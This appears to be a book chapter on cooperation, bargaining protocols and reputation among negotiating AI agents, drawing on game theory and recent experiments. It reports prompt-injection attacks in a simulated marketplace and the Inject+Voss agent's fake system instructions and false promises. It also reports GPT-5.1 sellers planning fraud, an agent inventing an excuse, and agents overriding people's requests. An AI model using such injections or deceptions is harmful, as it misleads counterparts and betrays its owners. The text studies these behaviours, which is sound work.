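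If agents share goals, they will help one another without payment or threats. *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (Durfee, 1992) explains the free help in early systems in much this way. One of its examples is the contract net, where an agent that can do a task and has no other commitment is assumed to take it on without reward. Another is result sharing, which Victor Lesser and colleagues developed for problems such as monitoring a country's air traffic. Each agent sees only part of the problem, so it passes its partial conclusions to the others without requiring anything in return.

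Some researchers objected that shared goals were contrived. They argued that nobody can instil common goals in autonomous agents, so cooperation has to start from selfishness. Others replied that these agents are artificial, so a designer can build them to have common goals.

The two sides had different systems in mind. A designer can give common goals to agents that all work for one owner, but someone selling a bicycle has no reason to use an agent that gives equal weight to the buyer's money. Whether agents share goals depends more on how many owners they have than on how many designers, which is why agents built on one company's models still haggled in Anthropic's staff market. The assumption of shared goals holds for many useful systems, including traffic sensors and a firm's own team of agents, where deposits and fines would add expense without solving any problem.

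Durfee adds that even adversaries share some goals, since opposing sports teams both want a fair competition. The bicycle agents similarly want a market where messages arrive and agents honor their deals. But just as a team that wants a fair match still won't let its opponent score, the agents' shared interest in an orderly market does not settle whether the price should be $55 or $75.

Agents may act incompatibly even when one owner has given them all the same goal. Durfee describes specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing who all want to make a good, profitable car but may disagree about how, because each interprets the goal using different knowledge and preferences. The same can happen with the promises about the latch and the van, even if one firm has told both agents to maximise the total payoff. If the seller's agent wrongly believes that the latch, which costs 1, is worth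 only 0.5 to the other side instead of 2, it will calculate that keeping its promise lowers the total by 0.5 and will break the promise in pursuit of the common goal.

Result sharing has a similar weakness, because agents with different partial views can reach contradictory conclusions. According to Edmund Durfee, they will eventually reach a complete solution if they exchange enough information, but only on the strong assumption that agents with the same information draw the same conclusions. Durfee and colleagues had already objected in 1987 to calling such agents benevolent. They considered the agents selfish because each took only actions that advanced its own interpretation of the goal.

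### Shared training in place of a shared owner

The assumption has returned with language models, in a form that does not require a single owner. Most prominent agents run on the same few families of models, which developers train to be considerate. One might therefore argue that agents with different owners share social goals, such as fairness and avoiding harm, and will cooperate to further them. If so, cooperation could extend even to open environments, provided that the agents entering them ran on well-trained models.

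In an experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra (2025), cited by the economists Erlei and Meub, people gave instructions to language-model agents that then negotiated for them. The agents reproduced human social norms, such as by often agreeing on fair splits. But the personalities of the people instructing them also affected their behavior, so the agents had not simply brought one shared set of goals with them.

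The main objection to the argument is that an agent loyal to its owner inherits its owner's conflicts. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle would pay up to $100. An agent that shared the seller's goals as fully as the buyer's might as well tell the seller this at the start, and the buyer would probably pay more. Few buyers would choose such an agent. Even two copies of one model will disagree more about the price the more faithfully they serve their owners.

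Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document the company uses to train its Claude models, describes this kind of loyalty. Under these guidelines, Claude acts for Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Everyone else in a conversation is an outsider, including another AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that is negotiating for a different person, much as in the bicycle sale. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but should not represent that party's interests. It should be courteous to other agents if they are courteous too, but it need not follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion if they prove adversarial.

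Anthropic gives different guidance for a team. When one copy of Claude directs several others, they treat it like a business or a user and normally follow its reasonable instructions. The directing copy treats what they send back as information and is not bound by any instructions in it. Requests from agents outside the team don't carry the weight of the directing copy's instructions.

The guidelines on honesty may help cooperation more than the ones on consideration. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should "basically never" lie to or deceive anyone it deals with, although it may keep its opinions to itself. A delivery agent that followed this rule would not report a cost of $50 when its true cost was $30, even if the lie would benefit its owner. The unpaid contract net would then work again between different owners, as long as they let their agents bid. Honesty helps less when the winner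 is paid the amount of its bid, because the bid is then an asking price, not a statement about costs, and an honest agent could still ask for $44.

Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the company's guidelines, which cover only its general-access models. An open environment will also contain agents whose developers have published no guidelines, or whose owners have told them to deceive.

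OpenAI rewrote its guidelines in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" as the first of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users direct the model's work, within limits that OpenAI and application developers set. Another of the values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The other party in a sale is clearly affected, so it should receive some care, but it does not direct the model's work.

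Both companies describe something like a decent estate agent, who does not lie to buyers but still tries to get a good price for the seller. Agents trained this way have manners and some limits in common, but the argument from shared training also requires common goals, which the guidelines do not provide.

Whether agents' goals converge may not matter much. Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 that stable societies do not need converging values. Neighbours who disagree about religion and politics can still live on the same street because they follow the same traffic rules and can take disputes to the same court. On this view, developers who want agents to deal with each other peacefully should put less effort into giving them the same values and more into rules that the agents can accept for different reasons.

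### A market where the seller knows best

A direct test of the argument from shared training is to put copies of one model on both sides of a market and give them a chance to cheat. Erlei and Meub (2026) did this with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They chose a market for credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

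Each market had four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. The sellers first posted a price for each treatment. Each buyer then used these prices to choose a seller or stay out, and anyone who chose a seller had to accept the treatment and pay the bill.

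Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. In an unregulated market, a purely selfish seller always does best by giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price, *p*. This solves the buyer's problem half the time, so the buyer gets 5 − *p* on average and should enter only if *p* is at most 3.4. Prices were whole numbers, so competition should drive *p* down to 3. The seller would then make 1 and the buyer 2, a total of 3 per sale. Honest treatment would create 10 minus an average cost of 4, or 6 per sale, so the expected fraud would halve the possible gain.

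Erlei and Meub varied one line of the sellers' instructions. They told some sellers to maximise only their own payoff, others to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and others to care only about the total payoff of the two. They gave the default sellers no objective. They also varied the market rules. In some markets, buyers could verify which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the price of the treatment they gave. In others, sellers were liable and had to solve the buyer's problem. Erlei and Meub ran 600 single-round markets, and further sets of 15 markets that ran for 16 rounds with the same agents.

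In the unregulated single-round markets, default sellers behaved like those told to maximise their own payoff. Both always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, but no buyers came. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff removed nearly all the fraud but did not always attract buyers. Sellers told to care about fairness posted average prices of about 4 and 8. If buyers had known these sellers were honest, they could have expected about 4 each, compared with 1.6 for staying out. But they saw only the prices, which were similar to those of sellers who planned to cheat, so they stayed out. Only the sellers told to maximise the total payoff attracted buyers, by charging so little that they lost money.

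Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered the market, but the cheating continued. The table shows average results for unregulated markets in which buyers could not recognise a seller from one round to the next. The first row comes from an earlier experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran with people. It had almost the same design, except that sellers also received 1.6 if they stayed out. Profits are per round, and efficiency is the share of the possible gain over staying out that the market achieved.

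| Sellers | Under-treatment of big problems | Overcharging | Profit per seller | Profit per buyer | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 2.36 | 1.21 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 62% | 2.04 | 1.61 | 47% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 1.31 | 2.50 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | −0.01 | 5.55 | 89% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | −0.82 | 6.23 | 87% |

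The default result counts against the argument from shared training. Every agent was a copy of the same model, and the sellers still planned to cheat the buyers whenever the rules allowed it. The evidence is limited, however, because the default instructions were not neutral. They told the model to act as a participant in an experiment and to "find a strategy to play this game", and they said it had no legal obligation to solve the other player's problem. The experimenters also called the two sides Player A and Player B, so the model had little indication that a real customer might be harmed. A shop's agent dealing with someone's broken car might behave better. Still, the experiment shows that any consideration for others the model had learned was too weak to stop it from planning to cheat when it was told it was playing a game.

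Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions changed their conduct almost completely, but an agent's owner normally writes its instructions. Under the default instructions, a seller made 2.04 per round and a buyer 1.61, for a total of 3.65. With fair-minded sellers, the total was 5.54. A firm that owned both agents would therefore tell the seller to be fair and gain 1.89 per pair. An owner of only the seller would leave the sentence out, because it would cut the seller's profit from 2.04 to slightly below zero. The old argument about one designer and one objective therefore applies here too, and the instruction to care about others has the same weakness as a promise in the prisoner's dilemma, since the seller's owner earns more without it.

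The rules of the market can reduce this conflict. Under liability, buyers always took part, even when sellers had no concern for them. Default and selfish sellers still overcharged where they could, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers. When buyers could verify the treatment over 16 rounds, fair-minded sellers made 0.85 per round, compared with 0.69 for default sellers and 0.54 for selfish ones, so an owner there would gain by telling its agent to be fair. Verification alone was not enough, since efficiency with default sellers fell to 9%. Erlei and Meub attribute much of the persistent cheating to the buyers, which judged sellers mainly by price and kept returning to those that had treated them badly.

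Honest sellers would attract customers more easily if buyers could see what those sellers' agents had been told to pursue. In an earlier experiment by Erlei, people played the experts, and those who cared about their customers' welfare could out-compete selfish experts by handing their decisions to a language model whose objective customers could see. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted the language model less than they trusted a human expert.

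## Negotiation between agents with different goals

Agents with different goals can often find a deal that leaves both their owners better off, but they usually have to negotiate to find it. In the 1990s, researchers worked out bargaining rules for programs that exchanged precise offers, and proved when honesty was an agent's best strategy. Language-model agents now negotiate in ordinary English with hardly any rules. In Anthropic's experiments, their success has depended more on which model they ran on than on whether their owners told them to be tough.

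### Public rules and private strategies

In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to decide how their companies' digital assistants will schedule appointments with one another. The designers agree on a protocol, a set of public rules about what agents may offer and when an offer becomes binding. Each designer then writes a strategy, which determines what their own agent does within those rules. The designers cannot dictate one another's strategies, but the protocol affects which strategies work best for them, so a good protocol can lead self-interested designers to build agents that behave well.

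Rosenschein and Zlotkin list five properties that designers might want in a negotiation protocol. A protocol is efficient if it leads to deals that cannot be improved for one agent without making them worse for another. It is stable if no agent gains by abandoning the strategy that the designers expect. It is simple if it needs little computation and few messages, distributed if it needs no central decision-maker, and symmetric if no agent has a special role. These properties can conflict. One designer may accept slightly worse deals to get them quickly, while another cares most about protection from manipulation. Rosenschein and Zlotkin leave that choice to the designers and try to establish which protocols have which properties.

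### Two couriers on a ring road

Suppose two couriers share a depot on a 12 km ring road, and a van costs 1 per kilometre to run. Courier A has deliveries 3 km and 5 km clockwise from the depot, and courier B has deliveries at the same distances anticlockwise. Working alone, each drives 5 km out and 5 km back, at a cost of 10. A single van driving the whole ring passes every address at a cost of 12, so pooling their deliveries saves 8 in total. Their agents have to decide how to share the cost.

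A deal is a way of dividing the deliveries and their cost. A courier's gain from a deal is what it would have spent alone minus what it spends under the deal. If A pays 3 of the 12 and B pays 9, A gains 7 and B gains 1, written as (7, 1).

The negotiation set contains the deals worth discussing, which are those that pass two tests. First, a deal must cost neither courier more than working alone, so neither will pay more than 10. Second, there must be no other deal that is better for one courier and no worse for the other, which rules out sending two vans. Here, the set contains every way of sharing the cost of 12 in which neither courier pays more than 10, with gains from (8, 0) to (0, 8).

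In the monotonic concession protocol, both agents make an offer at the same time. If either offer gives the other side at least as much as it asked for, they have a deal. Otherwise they go to another round, in which each agent either repeats its offer or makes one that is better for the other side. If both repeat their offers, the negotiation ends without a deal and each agent works alone.

The protocol does not determine who should concede. Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist, had proposed a rule for this in 1930, under which the side with more to lose from a breakdown gives way. An agent's risk is the share of its hoped-for gain that it would give up by accepting the other side's offer:

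risk = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) ÷ gain from own offer

An agent with a high risk has little to lose by holding out, because the other agent's offer is hardly better for it than no deal. The agent with the lower risk therefore concedes, and if the risks are equal, both do. Suppose A opens with (7, 1) and B with (1, 7). Each agent's risk is (7 − 1) ÷ 7, or 6/7, so both concede. If they concede one unit at a time, they settle on (4, 4), and each courier pays 6.

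| Round | A's offer: gains to A and B | B's offer: gains to A and B | Risk of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 1 | 1, 7 | 6/7 |
| 2 | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 4/6 |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | Agreement |

A greedier opening offer does not help an agent under this rule. If B had opened with the more moderate (3, 5), A's risk would have been 4/7 and B's 4/5, so A would have had to concede first.

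The agents end up at (4, 4) because their concessions lead them towards the deal with the largest product of gains. Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be the gains to A and B from A's offer, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ their gains from B's offer. A's risk is 1 − *a*₂/*a*₁ and B's is 1 − *b*₁/*b*₂, so A's risk is lower exactly when *a*₂*b*₂ is greater than *a*₁*b*₁. The agent with the lower risk concedes, and this is always the one whose offer has the smaller product. The product is 16 for (4, 4), compared with 15 for (5, 3) and 7 for (7, 1). The mathematician John Nash reached the same solution in 1950 from a list of conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet.

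The rule is not quite stable. Suppose the couriers could save 9, and their offers had reached (5, 4) and (4, 5). Both risks are 1/5, so both agents should concede, but each would do better by waiting for the other to move. If both wait, they lose the whole 9. They can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide who concedes. A simpler solution is to replace the several rounds with one, in which each agent makes a single offer. The offer with the larger product of gains wins, and a coin toss settles any tie. An agent that asks for too much loses to the other's offer, so its best strategy is to propose a deal with the largest product.

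### A delivery left off the list

So far, each agent has known all of the other's deliveries. Suppose instead that each has to declare its own, and A's agent declares only the delivery at 3 km. A's van will do the shared round. Working alone now appears to cost A only 6. It still costs B 10, and the shared round still costs 12, so pooling appears to save 6 + 10 − 12 = 4. The agents split this saving equally, so A pays 6 − 2 = 4 and B pays 10 − 2 = 8. The hidden delivery adds nothing to the cost because it is on the route that A's van is already driving. If A's agent had been honest, each would have paid 6, so the lie saves A 2 and makes B pay 2 more.

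This lie only changes how the gain is divided, but if both agents lie, the gain can be lost. If B's agent also hid its farther delivery, hoping that B's van would do the round, each courier would appear to need 6 to work alone, and the shared round would appear to save nothing. The agents would then not pool their deliveries, and each courier would spend 10 when it could have spent 6.

### When honesty is the best strategy

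A's lie succeeds because A's van is certain to pass the hidden address. An all-or-nothing deal removes that certainty by using a lottery to choose one courier, which makes all the declared deliveries at its own expense. The agents bargain over each courier's chance of being chosen. If both are honest, each has a one-half chance and pays 6 on average.

If A's agent hides the delivery at 5 km, it can bargain A's chance of making the trip down to one-third, for an apparent expected cost of 4. But two-thirds of the time, B's van goes out without the hidden parcel, and A has to deliver it separately at a cost of 10. A's true expected cost is therefore 12 × 1/3 + 10 × 2/3, or about 10.67. This is higher than both the expected cost of 6 if the agent had been honest and the cost of A working alone.

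In *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993) proved that an agent cannot gain by lying when deals are all-or-nothing and costs are concave. Costs are concave if adding a delivery to a list never costs more than adding it to just part of that list. The ring road meets this condition. In some settings where costs are not concave, an agent can gain by declaring a decoy, which is a delivery that it invents but can make real if necessary, for example by posting a parcel to itself.

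Auctions can reward honesty in a different way. In the earlier example, two delivery agents bid to collect the bicycle, which would cost one of them $30 and the other $40. The winner received the amount of its bid, so the agent with the lower cost had a reason to exaggerate. Under a rule named after the economist William Vickrey, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. The first agent then gets $40 whether it bids $30 or $39. If it bids $44, it loses a job that would have earned it $10, and if it bids below $30, it may have to work at a loss. Rosenschein and Zlotkin apply the rule to a telephone that collects bids for each call from long-distance companies. If the cheapest company can carry the call for 18 cents a minute and the next for 20, the caller pays 20. The extra 2 cents a minute gives companies a reason to bid honestly, and they no longer gain from spending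 money on guessing one another's costs.

Making both sides of a sale honest at once is harder. Suppose the bicycle's seller would accept $50 and its buyer would pay $100. The platform operator could charge the buyer the seller's stated minimum and pay the seller the buyer's stated maximum. Neither agent could then improve its price by misreporting, but the operator would have to contribute $50. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if each side's valuation is private and either might turn out to be higher, no voluntary protocol without a subsidy can both make honesty the best strategy and complete every sale that would benefit both sides. Even with well-designed rules, some bicycles will therefore remain unsold because an agent held out for a better price.

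### Paying for effort that nobody can see

An agent may report its costs honestly and still do a poor job. Kraus (1996), in *An Overview of Incentive Contracting*, used economic theory to show how one self-interested agent, the manager, can hire another, the contractor, without watching it closely. The contractor chooses how much effort to put in, but the manager sees only the result, which may also depend on luck. The contract therefore has to tie payment to results.

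Suppose a shop's agent hires a courier to deliver a parcel, and on-time delivery is worth 20 to the shop. Taking care costs the courier 4 and gives a 90% chance of arriving on time. Being careless costs it 1 and gives a 50% chance. If the shop pays a flat fee of 5, the courier keeps 4 by being careless and only 1 by taking care, so it will be careless. Now suppose the shop pays 8 for an on-time delivery and nothing for a late one. The courier expects 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 if it takes care and 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 if it is careless, so it will take care. The shop then expects 18 − 7.2 = 10.8. If it had paid just enough to cover the cost of a careless delivery, it would have expected only 10 − 1 = 9.

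If the shop could see how the courier worked, it could pay 4 for care and keep 14, so the hidden effort costs it 3.2. It can recover most of this by charging the courier 3 in advance, but a careful courier with bad luck would then lose 7. A courier that cannot afford such a loss will refuse the job or want more money. Kraus also considered repeated jobs, groups of contractors, and managers that compete for the same contractor.

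For software agents, effort often means computing time. An agent selling a market survey, for instance, could save money by using a cheaper model or reading fewer sources, and the buyer might not be able to tell from the finished report.

### Project Deal: haggling without a protocol

Anthropic's staff market had almost none of the structure that Rosenschein and Zlotkin recommended. A program chose agents at random to take turns on Slack, where each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The bicycle sale still resembled monotonic concession, with each agent moving towards the other's price until they met halfway. The buyer's agent had already disclosed that it could spend up to $100, which a shrewd bargainer would have kept private, but the seller's agent did not exploit this.

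The participants were 69 Anthropic employees who volunteered, and each was interviewed beforehand for less than ten minutes. Each agent had $100 to spend, and its owner later received that amount as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. In two of the four parallel markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know about this difference, or which market would lead to real exchanges, until they had answered a survey about the results. The market with real exchanges was one of the two that used only Opus, and it produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The four markets together produced 782 deals.

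Opus agents did better on most measures. The same people took part in both mixed markets, so Anthropic could compare each person's results under the two models.

| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling an item | about 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 more | Yes |
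| Price paid when buying | $2.45 less | Yes |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars was a substantial difference. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against one another. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35 after a buyer negotiated. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed sales, and Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

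People represented by the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. An average near the middle could conceal complaints in both directions, but satisfaction with individual deals did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results after seeing the results of all four markets side by side. That split could easily be due to chance.

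Telling agents to bargain aggressively made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay significantly less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since the one that bought the bicycle kept up its cowboy persona throughout.

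The market applied the same rules to every agent, as a symmetric protocol should, but more skilled agents still had an advantage. A protocol with a simple best strategy would reduce that advantage. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the best strategy is to bid the owner's true cost, which a small model can do as well as a large one. Rules that require little skill would most help owners who cannot tell when their agents are bargaining badly.

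The agents also made mistakes unrelated to haggling. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

Other markets may work differently. The participants had volunteered, had free money to spend and would see their trading partners at work. One told his agent he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Every agent ran on one developer's models, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. The experiment shows that language-model agents can complete ordinary sales between cooperative people, but it does not establish whether they could do so safely among strangers.

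### Offers that arrive first and offers that deceive

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested a more competitive setting, a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for competing businesses. An assistant searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposals and pays for one of them. Customers wanted, for example, a particular meal or help with home improvements. The researchers invented these customers and businesses, so they knew what each purchase was worth and could compare the results with the best possible ones. In this respect the simulation was more informative than Project Deal, where nobody knew exactly how much an item was worth to its new owner.

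Assistants running on the most advanced models came close to the best possible results, but only when the search gave them ideal matches. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

This bias weakens the incentive to bargain well, because if customers' agents take the first acceptable offer, a business gains more from replying quickly than from cutting its price or improving its service. The contract net avoided this because managers set a deadline for bids. A marketplace could similarly hold all proposals until a fixed time and show them together, although an assistant might still favour the one listed first.

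Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses try to manipulate the assistants. Some used methods familiar from human sales, such as false credentials and invented popularity. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message in the hope that the receiving model will follow them. Some models resisted nearly every attempt, while others sent their customers' money to the manipulator. These models were from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones fall for such tricks. But bargaining theory usually assumes that a message can at most mislead the other side, whereas prompt injection can make an agent act against its own owner.

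### Whether ruthlessness pays

Prompt injection also succeeded in a much larger contest. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pitted the agents against one another in over 180,000 negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with several issues. An agent called Inject+Voss used messages that looked like system instructions to ask its counterparts to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and falsely promised that it would not see the answers. It performed very well, especially at claiming value for itself.

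Apart from such tricks, friendliness was associated with success. One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it completed too few deals to claim much value. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached agreements, did well for itself and left its counterparts with a good impression. Before every negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its objectives, its priorities and when it should walk away.

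The success of Therapist 2.0 suggests that an agent can be warm while conceding very little. The competition cannot fully separate the effects of warmth and skill, because the people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, gave a slightly different result. In September, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. 201 employees took part, according to the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about six times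 as much.

The two studies can be reconciled. Ruthlessness hurts an agent's results when it drives the other side away, as it often did in the competition. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that in the book market, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that nobody would end up without one. This left some owners slightly worse off and others better off, as the cooperative instructions had asked.

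Anthropic concluded that the book market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners. Even an agent that bargained well could end up with a book its owner did not want to read. Anthropic had asked participants to rank ten books and compared their rankings with their agents'. For any two books, an agent agreed with its owner about which was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

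*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups got worse results when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. This held in all four settings it simulated, which were everyday tasks where several people shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them.

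Simple rules helped, although the right rule depended on the task. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. When they ordered food, the most useful rule blocked an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. Many of these failures would have occurred even if the agents' goal had been a fair outcome, so rules of encounter have to prevent confusion as well as selfishness.

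### What an agent owes the other side

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, that the company had consulted law firms about how its agents should bargain for people. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. Possible uses ranged from haggling over goods to negotiating a salary. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of two agents that might settle the price of a second-hand bicycle without checking with their owners.

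Anthropic was reportedly considering how often an agent should check back with the user during a negotiation. Frequent checks would help with the problem of the unwanted book, but they would make the agent much less convenient. Another issue was how suspicious an agent should be of other agents. The success of Inject+Voss is a good reason for some suspicion, but an agent that trusted no messages could not make a deal. The company had also explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it had to follow.

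In their report on the book market, Anthropic's researchers noted that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggested that software agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent had understood its client. Unlike an exam in bargaining technique, that test would address the main weakness they had found.

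凤凰网 reported that the company was also working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. If only one developer adopts such norms, they are a strategy in Rosenschein and Zlotkin's sense, and other developers' agents can exploit them. For example, an agent that always revealed its owner's true minimum would do badly against one that did not. The norms would become a protocol only if rival developers also accepted them, or if a platform operator required them of every agent it admitted.

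## Reciprocity, reputation and identity

If two agents meet only once, an agent that keeps its promise has no way to respond to a partner that doesn't. If they expect to meet again, each can make its future help depend on how the other behaves now, which is called direct reciprocity. Agents that seldom meet the same partner twice can use reputation instead, so that an agent that cheats loses the help of agents it has never dealt with. Both methods require agents to recognise one another, but a program can change its name far more easily than a person can.

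### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Suppose a bicycle workshop and a collector trade regularly through their agents, and each agent makes a promise in every sale. Each agent gets 2 if both keep their promises and 1 if both break them. If only one breaks its promise, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each sale there is a fixed chance, called the continuation probability *δ*, that the two will trade again.

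Let each agent keep its promises until the other breaks one, and then break every promise from then on. An agent with such a partner can compare two expected totals. If it always keeps its promises, it gets 2 now, 2 more with probability *δ*, and so on:

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − *δ*)

If it breaks its promise, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

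Keeping promises earns at least as much as breaking them when the continuation probability *δ* is at least (3 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.5. At *δ* = 0.8, which means five sales on average, keeping promises earns 10 and breaking them earns 7. At *δ* = 0.4, keeping them earns about 3.3 and breaking them about 3.7, so the agents cheat.

Permanent retaliation is harsh because one lost message can end cooperation for good. A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, in which an agent keeps its first promise and then copies its partner's last move. An agent that cheats a tit-for-tat partner once and then makes amends gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next, so with these payoffs the threshold is again 0.5. But when both agents use tit-for-tat, one mistaken defection leads them to take turns punishing each other, and they average 1.5 per round instead of 2.

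Repeated dealings no longer sustain cooperation if both agents know which round is the last. If they know that the tenth sale will be the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Since both will cheat in the tenth sale, good behaviour in the ninth earns no reward, so they cheat in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to make language-model agents cooperate, therefore uses a weighted coin toss after each round to decide whether to play another. Outside experiments, an agent's owner often knows more than the trading partner about when the relationship will end. For example, a collector who is about to move abroad can tell their agent that this purchase is the last.

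Even with an uncertain end, it is an equilibrium for both agents to break every promise, just as it is for them to cooperate. If the workshop's agent always breaks its promises, the collector's agent gets 0 by keeping a promise and 1 by breaking it, so it does best to break them all as well. The table shows expected totals at a continuation probability of 0.8.

| Workshop's agent (rows), collector's agent (columns) | Keep promises until cheated | Always break promises |
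|---|---|---|
| Keep promises until cheated | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| Always break promises | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An agent should start by cooperating if it thinks its partner has more than a one-quarter chance of doing the same. This condition is much easier to meet than certainty, but an agent that expects strangers to defect will still defect against them, and they will defect in return.

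### Programs that trade pieces of a file

The file-sharing networks of the 2000s tested reciprocity on a large scale. Anyone could join, and the users were strangers running programs written by different developers. Sending a file uses the sender's upload capacity and benefits only the receiver, so each user gains by downloading files without sending any.

Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, did nothing to discourage users from downloading without sharing. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled its traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all search responses. Many others shared only files that nobody wanted, and about 63% of the hosts that shared files never answered a search in the sample. Gnutella concealed who was requesting files, so the study could not measure how much the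 users who shared nothing took from others.

Adar and Huberman warned that free riding might cause peer-to-peer networks to collapse, and *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported a further decline in Gnutella's performance. But *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks*, which used mathematical models, found that these networks can work well despite a great deal of free riding. A few generous hosts can supply many others until their connections are full.

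Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent so that fast downloads depend on uploads. In *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003), he explains that the program cuts a file into pieces, which the users who want the file send to one another. Every ten seconds, each program selects which others to send to, four by default. It sends to those that have recently sent it data fastest and temporarily stops sending to the rest. It also sends to one program regardless of what it has received from it, and picks a new one every 30 seconds. Cohen compares this trial upload to the opening move of tit-for-tat. The trial gives newcomers something to trade and may reveal a better partner.

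This exchange has a last round because a program with the whole file has nothing left to download from the others. Cohen observed that users often stopped uploading at that point, although it was considered polite to continue for a while. Some uploads continued only because the user had not yet returned to close the window.

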